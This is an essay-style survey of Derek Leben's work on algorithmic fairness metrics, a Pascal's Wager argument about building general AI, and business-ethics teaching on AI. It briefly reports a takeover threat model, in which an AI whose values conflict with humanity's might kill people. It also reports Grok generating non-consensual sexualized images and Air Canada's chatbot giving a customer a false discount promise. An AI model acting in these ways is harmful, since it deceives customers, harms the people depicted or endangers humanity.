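When α is 1, the formula is the sum of the logarithms of everyone's welfare. A higher α gives more weight to people who are badly off. Suppose a loan would raise Carl's welfare from 10 to 13 or Dina's from 2 to 3. With α at 0, the rule is utilitarian and Carl gets the loan, because he gains more. With α at 1, Dina gets it, because her welfare rises by 50% and his by 30%. As α grows without limit, the rule becomes maximin.

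The researchers applied this to three invented cases where one group starts out worse off. In the first, members of that group gain somewhat less from a job interview because they are less likely to be hired. In the second, some of them gain more than anyone else from a university place. In the last, a mortgage would harm a third of the group, because people who cannot repay lose their homes.

A fairly low α was usually enough for demographic parity. If 60% of all candidates get an interview, for example, parity requires an α of about 0.83. An α of 1, the most widely defended value, typically means selecting a larger share of the disadvantaged group than of everyone else. In the mortgage case, however, no value of α produces parity if a lender approves 80% of applicants, because parity would mean lending to people whom the loan would harm.

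Equality of opportunity, which the paper calls equalized odds, turned out to be less demanding than demographic parity. It generally requires a lower α when there are fewer places than qualified candidates. When there are as many places as qualified candidates, it requires selecting exactly the qualified people, which is the same as accuracy. Positive predictive parity is almost always met when places are scarce, since almost everyone selected is qualified. It becomes informative only when more people are selected than are qualified, as may happen with parole.

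These results depend on invented benefits, spread evenly between limits the researchers chose. They also leave open what α should be, which is much the same moral question as which metric to use. But they show that equal rates can be a poor indicator of welfare. *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* (2024) supports this by proving that maximizing welfare and optimizing under a parity constraint are different rules for choosing an algorithm. In one of its examples, the more the designer cares about fairness, the more the constraint reduces welfare.

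The paper also applies maximin outside car crashes. With a high enough α, all places go to the disadvantaged group until every member who would benefit has one, which few employers or universities would accept.

### The theory in *AI Fairness*

Leben's book *AI Fairness: Designing Equal Opportunity Algorithms* (2025) proposes a theory of algorithmic justice inspired by Rawls. According to Miller's *In AI Fairness, Derek Leben Proposes a Theory of Algorithmic Justice*, an article from Carnegie Mellon, the theory's core principles include autonomy, equal treatment and equal impact. Under this theory, an AI system should reach a "minimally acceptable level of accuracy", avoid irrelevant attributes and provide equal opportunity.

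People in Rawls's original position might want these things because they would not know which group they belonged to, and none of them would gain from a tool barely more accurate than chance. But *Ethics for Robots* used the original position to support maximin, which can allow very unequal chances if they help the worst-off. Rawls had a separate principle for jobs and offices, under which equally talented and motivated people should have the same prospects whatever class they were born into. He gave this principle priority over improving the position of the worst-off. Leben's requirement of equal opportunity looks closer to it than to the maximin rule he proposed for cars.

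The book's subtitle also suggests a metric called equality of opportunity. This works well for loans, where it means that people who would repay are equally likely to be approved in every group. Parole is harder because the tool predicts dangerousness. In Leben's 2020 example, a board could raise the share of black reoffenders it identifies to 93% by relabeling about 80 of the 100 low-risk black prisoners as high risk. If the board had no way to tell those 100 prisoners apart, the false positive rate for black prisoners would rise from 17% to 84%.

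The board could instead lower the white rate to 64% by releasing about 93 more white prisoners, of whom about 84 would reoffend. This would cut the tool's overall accuracy from 86% to 77%, while relabeling the black prisoners would leave it unchanged. A company that looked only at accuracy would therefore miss who is harmed. For a prisoner, the opportunity is release, so equal opportunity more plausibly means that peaceful prisoners in every group have the same chance of getting out. This standard is called false positive parity, and it is the metric behind ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS.

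Penguin Random House, which distributes the book for MIT Press, says the book discusses when sacrifices for fairness are acceptable. Requiring only a minimum level of accuracy suggests that a company may sometimes have to give up accuracy above that level for fairness. The loss of accuracy is not always large. The online lender Upstart told American Banker (*In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*) that it had found a change that made its credit model fairer without reducing its accuracy.

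One of the book's cases is the Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs. In 2019 a woman who shared all her assets with her husband found that his credit limit was 20 times hers, according to RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019). Goldman Sachs replied that it did not know applicants' gender. Fortune (2019) reported that the chief executive of its bank also told customers that many low limits went to people whose existing cards were in a spouse's name, which can leave them with little credit history of their own. New York's financial regulator found no evidence of bias, according to *Apple Card never intended to offend*. Still, the bank's explanation shows how a system that ignores gender can treat applicants equally without having an equal impact on men and women.

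The requirement to avoid irrelevant attributes also depends on what "irrelevant" means. Miller mentions two of the book's examples, how long someone charges their phone at night and how much education their parents had. Either might help to predict whether a person repays a loan, so "irrelevant" cannot just mean "useless for prediction". Autonomy could help to rule out parents' education, since nobody chooses it. But people do choose how long to charge their phones, and that would still be an odd reason to deny someone a loan.

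The book also covers algorithmic affirmative action, where equal treatment and equal impact can conflict. A university that lowers its cutoff score for a disadvantaged group treats applicants differently to make the results more equal. Fairness metrics based on error rates do not directly apply to personalized pricing, because a price is not correct or incorrect in the way that a prediction about reoffending is.

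Image generators have a similar problem, since there is no correct picture of "a CEO". OpenAI's DALL-E 2 produced white men 97% of the time for prompts like this, according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities. OpenAI responded by adding words such as "African" or "Asian" to users' prompts. Google's Gemini made a worse mistake in 2024 when it produced images of racially diverse Nazis, as TIME reported. Leben thinks the companies were right to try to make their systems fairer, but that their methods were "the wrong ones".

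mathbabe's *Google’s mistake with Gemini* (2024) is more pessimistic, arguing that fairness depends on context and that Google's mistake was to think it could be done at scale. A credit score may be a fair basis for an interest rate, for example, but not for deciding how long someone with a broken leg gets unemployment insurance. Leben can accept the example, because his theory excludes attributes that are irrelevant to a particular decision. But someone still has to judge what is relevant each time, and this limits how much a general theory can settle in advance.

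In a November 2025 interview on the podcast Bridging the Gaps, Leben discussed how companies might prioritize among the metrics and balance commercial goals with their responsibilities to society. His book also advises regulators, who have to decide how existing laws apply to AI. That has become harder in the United States, at least in lending. Upturn's *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) describes the current administration's efforts to dismantle fair lending rules.

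### Are the metrics conditions of fairness?

Fleisher argues that unequal rates are only evidence of unfairness, and that the strength of that evidence depends on what else we know. He thinks people misunderstand fairness metrics by treating equal rates as a requirement for a fair system, or even as the definition of fairness.

One of Fleisher's examples is a school that gives cash to students who are likely to drop out without it. If the false positive rates for black and white students differ, we have some reason to suspect bias. But if the school deliberately gives more of the money to black students to redress past wrongs, the rates will differ, and Fleisher thinks the program is still entirely fair. The school could also make the rates equal by giving cash to everyone, even if its predictions were biased.

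Fleisher does not cite Leben. The view he criticizes that is closest to Leben's is contextualism, which holds that different metrics are conditions of fairness in different settings. He argues that the same error rates can result from discrimination, negligence or a reasonable attempt to correct an injustice, so the rates alone cannot explain what is wrong with a system. Much the same objection can be made against the 2020 paper, which treats error rates as the thing to distribute fairly. It has less force against the 2024 paper, which judges the metrics by how selections affect people's welfare.

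The disagreement matters most when engineers train a system to satisfy a metric. If equal rates are only a sign of fairness, forcing them to be equal may remove the evidence of an injustice without correcting it. Fleisher's view gives companies less definite instructions than a required metric would, but it fits how US courts have traditionally handled disparate impact in hiring. A large gap in selection rates can require an employer to justify its methods, but it does not prove that the employer broke the law.

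## Business ethics teaching and public arguments about AI

In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, a 2020 article for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, Leben asked whether anyone should build general AI, meaning AI that would match or exceed people at every kind of thinking. He wanted to know how high the risk of it destroying humanity would have to be to outweigh everything we might gain from it.

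Physicists faced a similar question in 2008, when the German chemist Otto Rössler sued over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Rössler feared it would create a miniature black hole and destroy the Earth. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, but none said it was impossible.

Anti-natalism about AI is Leben's name for the position that general AI is too dangerous to create. He has in mind the worries of writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he turns them into an argument with three premises:

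- If an event has a plausible chance of causing an infinite loss, its risk outweighs any finite benefit.
- The destruction of humanity by AI would be an infinite loss.
- There is a plausible chance that AI will destroy humanity.

If all three premises are true, the risks of AI outweigh any benefits it could have. Leben finds the premises and the argument "extremely credible". For the last premise, he relies on Bostrom, who argued that an AI could have any of a huge variety of values. A very powerful AI's values would therefore probably conflict with ours at some point, and killing us might be the easiest way to end the conflict.

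The first premise comes from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician. Pascal argued that anyone who gives God's existence any chance should believe, because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is worth more than any finite reward. Leben thinks the standard objections to this as an argument for religion are very effective, and he borrows only its structure. He adds "plausible" to exclude far-fetched fears like Rössler's.

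That addition is awkward because a risk just below the threshold counts for nothing, while a risk just above it outweighs any finite benefit. Leben doesn't say where the threshold lies or why so much should depend on crossing it.

Although he finds the anti-natalist argument credible, Leben thinks it leaves something out. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Last Question" (1956), humanity spreads across the universe largely thanks to AI, and then has to find a way to survive the universe's slow loss of usable energy. Perhaps we too will face threats that we can survive only with the help of a superintelligent AI. If so, refusing to build one would also end in extinction. Leben calls this Catastrophe β, and extinction caused by AI Catastrophe α:

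| Choice | If catastrophe follows | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Create general AI | Infinite loss (α) | Finite gains |
| Do not create it | Infinite loss (β) | Things stay as they are |

Leben argues that if both catastrophes are plausible, the two infinite losses cancel each other out. Only the last column then matters, and it clearly favors AI, because the possible gains include an end to poverty, disease and war. His argument is much like the "many gods" objection to Pascal, that Pascal overlooked other gods who might punish people for believing in his.

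### Do the two catastrophes cancel out?

Infinite losses don't cancel the way equal debts do. The expected value of a choice is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If extinction is an infinite loss, both choices have an expected value of minus infinity. Comparing them would require subtracting infinity from infinity, which is undefined, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*.

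We can see why from the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. If we remove all of them, nothing is left, but if we remove only the even ones, which are also infinitely many, infinitely many remain. Ordinary benefits can't break the tie either, because adding a benefit such as an end to poverty to minus infinity still gives minus infinity.

Some defenders of Pascal say we should choose between infinite values by their probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes George Schlesinger's principle to this effect and mentions a similar proposal by Amanda Askell. For AI, this would mean choosing whichever option is least likely to end in catastrophe. If building AI were even slightly more dangerous than not building it, the anti-natalist would be right after all. The benefits would matter only if the two options were exactly as dangerous as each other.

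Leben's cancelling step works more like the rule for ties in his 2017 crash paper, where the car ignores equal values and compares what remains. In the AI argument, the tied value is extinction, and ignoring it leaves a choice between finite gains and no gains. But under this rule, building AI would be the right choice even if it had a 50% chance of killing everyone and not building it had a 1% chance.

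It is simpler to treat extinction as an enormous but finite loss. Some philosophers doubt that infinite value makes sense anyway, and Leben himself says only that the loss is "perhaps" infinite. Let L be the size of the loss, p the chance of catastrophe with AI, q the chance without it, and B the expected value of AI's ordinary benefits. Building AI is then worth B − pL, and not building it is worth −qL. Building is better only if

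B > (p − q)L.

If the two chances are equal, the right side is zero and any benefit is enough, as Leben says. If AI makes us safer overall, we should build it even if it brings no other benefits. If it adds to the danger, the size of the increase matters. Suppose extinction would be 100 times as bad as AI's benefits would be good. Then building AI is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point.

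Leben's argument therefore works only if the two chances are close, but he argues only that both are plausible. He thinks Catastrophe β is well above the threshold but calls this "only a personal credence". His case against the anti-natalist still partly succeeds, because anyone who wants to stop AI has to consider what might happen to us without it, and the original three premises leave this out.

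He makes the same point about nuclear weapons. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that they had kept the peace between large states. If nothing else could have done so, people who opposed nuclear weapons should have considered the risk of a terrible war without them. Leben calls Waltz's claim extremely contentious and doesn't defend it. Even if Waltz was right, we would want to know which kind of war was more likely before deciding that the two risks cancel out.

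Leben's table also leaves out the option of waiting. Many of the dangers that might require a superintelligent AI to prevent them are remote, and the one in Asimov's story is many billions of years away. Catastrophe β is therefore mainly a reason to build general AI eventually, and researchers could first spend time making it safer.

To see what a delay might be worth, let s be the amount by which it lowers the risk from AI, r the chance that humanity dies out in the meantime for lack of AI, and b the benefits people miss while they wait. Waiting is better if

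(s − r)L > b.

If ten years of research would lower the risk from 10% to 8%, and the chance of dying out during those years were 0.1%, waiting would be worth 1.9% of L. If extinction were 100 times as bad as AI's benefits are good, that would be nearly twice the value of all those benefits.

This assumes that somebody can make everyone wait. If one company holds back and its rivals don't, the rivals' AI may still cause Catastrophe α. Holding back then does little for anyone's safety, so the company has less reason to do it. Leben discussed his article on the Plato's Cave podcast in April 2021, in an episode that also covered the control problem (how to keep a powerful AI doing what people want) and our ability to control the course of AI development.

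Companies in this position are like the fishermen who overfish their lake. Each may do better by building, whatever the others do, even if all would prefer that everyone waited. Leben thinks morality evolved to solve this kind of problem, so his own theory seems to favor looking for an enforceable agreement before accepting the gamble. He doesn't consider this in his *Philosophy Now* article.

### AI ethics as business ethics

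Leben's later work is mostly about systems that companies already use. After moving to Carnegie Mellon's business school, he developed an MBA course called "Ethics and AI", which he described in "Using Business Ethics to Teach AI Ethics" (*Teaching Ethics*, 2024). According to the abstract on PhilPeople, teachers of AI ethics and business ethics can learn a lot from each other, because old debates about responsible companies can frame the new problems. Schultz and Seele (2022) had also argued that business ethics could benefit from catching up with the challenges of AI in organizations.

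Leben holds that asking whether a company designs and uses AI responsibly is also asking whether it does business responsibly. This is persuasive for much of AI ethics, because companies build most of these systems and people were arguing about what firms owe to customers, workers and the public long before machine learning. The view fits some of his own cases less well, since parole boards and armies are not businesses, and the decision to build general AI affects people who will never deal with the company that builds it.

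In *Ethical AI*, an article from Carnegie Mellon, Davis describes the course. Students begin with basic AI concepts and four ethical theories, then take six modules, each on a different ethical issue. The modules roughly follow the order in which data moves through a system, starting with data ownership and later covering topics such as transparency and fairness.

This order makes sense for a lender, for example. Before it trains a model, the lender has to decide whether it may use data from customers' phones. Once the model is running, the lender has to decide how much to tell people about why they were refused. It can then look at who gets loans and who doesn't. An early mistake may be hard to correct, since a lender that has trained its model on data it shouldn't have used can't easily take that data out again.

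Business ethics can also contribute to debates about data ownership. For example, a hospital might want to sell its patients' scans to a company developing a cancer detector. A utilitarian might approve because the detector would save lives. A libertarian would ask whether the patients agreed to the sale. A contractarian would ask which rule people would accept if they didn't know whether they were one of the patients, a shareholder in the company or someone whose cancer the detector finds.

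Suppose the patients did agree, by signing a form on the way into surgery. Business ethicists have argued for decades about agreements like this, for example when workers accept dangerous jobs because they have no better offer. Their arguments apply to the hospital too, since a signature means less when refusing would have had serious consequences. But medical data raises a problem that an ordinary contract does not, because a genetic test, for instance, can reveal facts about a patient's relatives, who never signed anything.

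Students on the course write argumentative papers and give presentations in which they defend the policies of real companies. This is good practice for managers, who often have to explain decisions that other people made. But a student who has to defend a company's policy starts with the conclusion and then looks for reasons, which is close to what Leben, in early work with Hricko, called rationalization. The course also teaches students to criticize company policies, which may be the best protection against this habit.

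The course has changed since the article. The 2025–2026 catalogue entry for Carnegie Mellon University's *Ethics and AI* lists seven principles: autonomy, explainability, benefit, responsibility or control, non-discrimination, fairness and dignity. Each is paired with a different area of business, including transportation, healthcare, media, lending and marketing. The course is an elective, with 100 minutes of lectures and a 50-minute recitation each week.

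An Air Canada case illustrates the principle of responsibility. In 2022 the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer he could get a discount on a flight after a death in his family. The airline refused to pay, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held it responsible for what its chatbot had told him. An obvious comparison from business ethics is a company whose sales clerk makes a promise by mistake. The comparison gets weaker as software acts more independently, a subject Leben took up in a 2025 blog post, "The Ethical Challenges of AI Agents".

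### Measuring what chatbots do to students

Leben and Lily Morse, who teaches management at the University of Denver, wrote guidelines for instructors on using AI to teach business ethics and negotiation. Carnegie Mellon University's *Tepper School Expert Guides Instructors on AI's Impact on Student Thinking* summarizes the article, which was due to appear in the *Journal of Management Inquiry*. Students in an ethics course can use chatbots such as ChatGPT to test the strength of an argument, while those in a negotiation course can use them to prepare for a negotiation and evaluate how it went.

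Leben and Morse worry that students who rely on a chatbot will think less for themselves, and they also mention bias, errors and cheating. They want the field to agree on common benchmarks, which could include tests of students' skills without AI. They also recommend long-term studies comparing students taught with and without AI, and thorough testing of the models for accuracy, bias and safety.

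Testing students without AI is probably the most useful of these ideas. If students write better essays with a chatbot, the improvement may disappear when they have to reason alone in a meeting, and a teacher who grades only the essays can't tell whether it will. If students choose whether to use AI, those who use it may also have differed from the comparison group from the start, so assigning students at random would help.

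Agreeing on a benchmark for ethical reasoning is harder. Graders can check whether a student has understood an objection, but they may also reward confident, well-organized prose, which chatbots produce easily. The guidelines are a plan for testing whether chatbots help, and the results could differ between the two subjects.

Morse's own research on negotiations with AI chatbots, described in the University of Denver's *The Daniels Effect*, found that people change their behavior even when the chatbot is programmed to act fairly. Students who practice against a chatbot may therefore learn habits that don't carry over to negotiations with people. Testing them afterwards against a human partner would show whether this happens.

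### Advice to companies and the public

Leben also works outside the university through his consulting group, Ethical Algorithms. According to his profile at Plato's Cave, he has worked with governments and companies to turn ethical principles for AI into policies, and to develop industry standards for fairness, responsibility and net benefit. The profile lists no clients, so it is hard to tell what they changed as a result.

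He set out his general advice to companies in October 2025 on *The Road to Accountable AI*, a podcast with Kevin Werbach. He said that AI ethics used to be mostly about robots, drones and self-driving cars, but that since ChatGPT, companies have needed specific recommendations they can defend. As in *AI Fairness*, he wants companies to reject features of a person that are irrelevant to the task, even if those features help with prediction.

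Leben draws on the philosopher Michael Sandel as well as Rawls to decide what is relevant. He argues that we can judge objectively what a system is for and what qualifies someone for it. Sandel often uses Aristotle's example that the best flutes should go to the best players, because the purpose of a flute is to be played well.

Loans are a harder case, because a lender could say that their purpose is to make money. Then even the phone-charging habits from *AI Fairness* are relevant if they predict repayment. Leben could reply that loans are for people who manage their money responsibly, and that phone charging has little to do with that. This seems a better account of what applicants deserve to be judged on, but a lender can reject it without getting any facts wrong. Sandel has also criticized Rawls for trying to settle questions of justice without a view of what is good, so Leben may not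 be able to draw on both here.

Once a company has decided which features are relevant, it can check whether its system uses only those. Leben recommends counterfactual tools, which show whether a feature affects a decision. Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 600 points, and an applicant has 610. If changing only how long she charges her phone lowers her score to 595, that habit decided whether she got the loan.

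The simplest test of this kind can miss indirect effects. If a system never sees applicants' gender, there is no gender to switch, but the system may still put women at a disadvantage, as Goldman Sachs's explanation of the Apple Card's limits suggests. To detect this, the company would have to estimate how a woman's credit history would have looked if she had been a man, which depends on assumptions about how gender affects people's finances.

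Leben also tells companies to treat ethics as "navigation, not mere compliance". Regulation of AI is uncertain, and a company that only follows the law will have no guidance on questions the law doesn't cover. He wants companies to make principled choices and explain the trade-offs honestly to customers, investors and regulators, while accepting that any choice will be controversial. In *Beyond the Ivory Tower*, Lange makes a similar case for ethicists in business, who he thinks are particularly useful where the law gives no definite answer.

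Other guests on Werbach's podcast doubt that better reasoning is what companies lack most. Ravit Dotan argues that companies often know what they should do, but hand ethics to separate teams with little power and give engineers reasons not to raise concerns. Trey Causey adds that when such teams prevent harm, nobody notices. If they are right, a manager who has taken Leben's course may reach a good conclusion and be unable to act on it. In *Why 'AI Ethics' Is a Misnomer*, Walther (2026) is concerned that the term "AI ethics" can misplace accountability. Leben's emphasis on business ethics helps a little, since it puts the responsibility on companies and their managers.

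In 2026 Leben discussed Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, on the Tepper School's podcast, Tepperspectives. The episode, *Grok, Ethics, and Generative AI*, covers what users should consider before they create or alter images of other people, and what policies companies should adopt to prevent harm. The episode notes link to a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate on the flood of sexualized images Grok had produced on X, Musk's social network.

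Fairness metrics are little use here, because an image generator that undressed men and women at equal rates would be no better. Leben's contractarian theory is more helpful. Someone who didn't know whether they would be the user or the person in the photograph would probably want a ban on sexualized images made without consent, because the user loses only some entertainment, while the person in the photograph may be humiliated in front of everyone they know. Maximin supports the ban for the same reason. A utilitarian would very likely agree, although the enjoyment of a large enough audience could in theory outweigh the harm to one victim.

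*Ethics for Robots* also gives consent priority, letting a patient's clear refusal override the care robot's calculation. A company could apply the same idea by requiring permission before its software alters a picture of a real person. The rule would need exceptions, such as one for satire, because few politicians would consent to a satirical cartoon of themselves. People behind the veil of ignorance would have good reason to want such cartoons, since most of them would turn out to be citizens who benefit from being able to mock the powerful.
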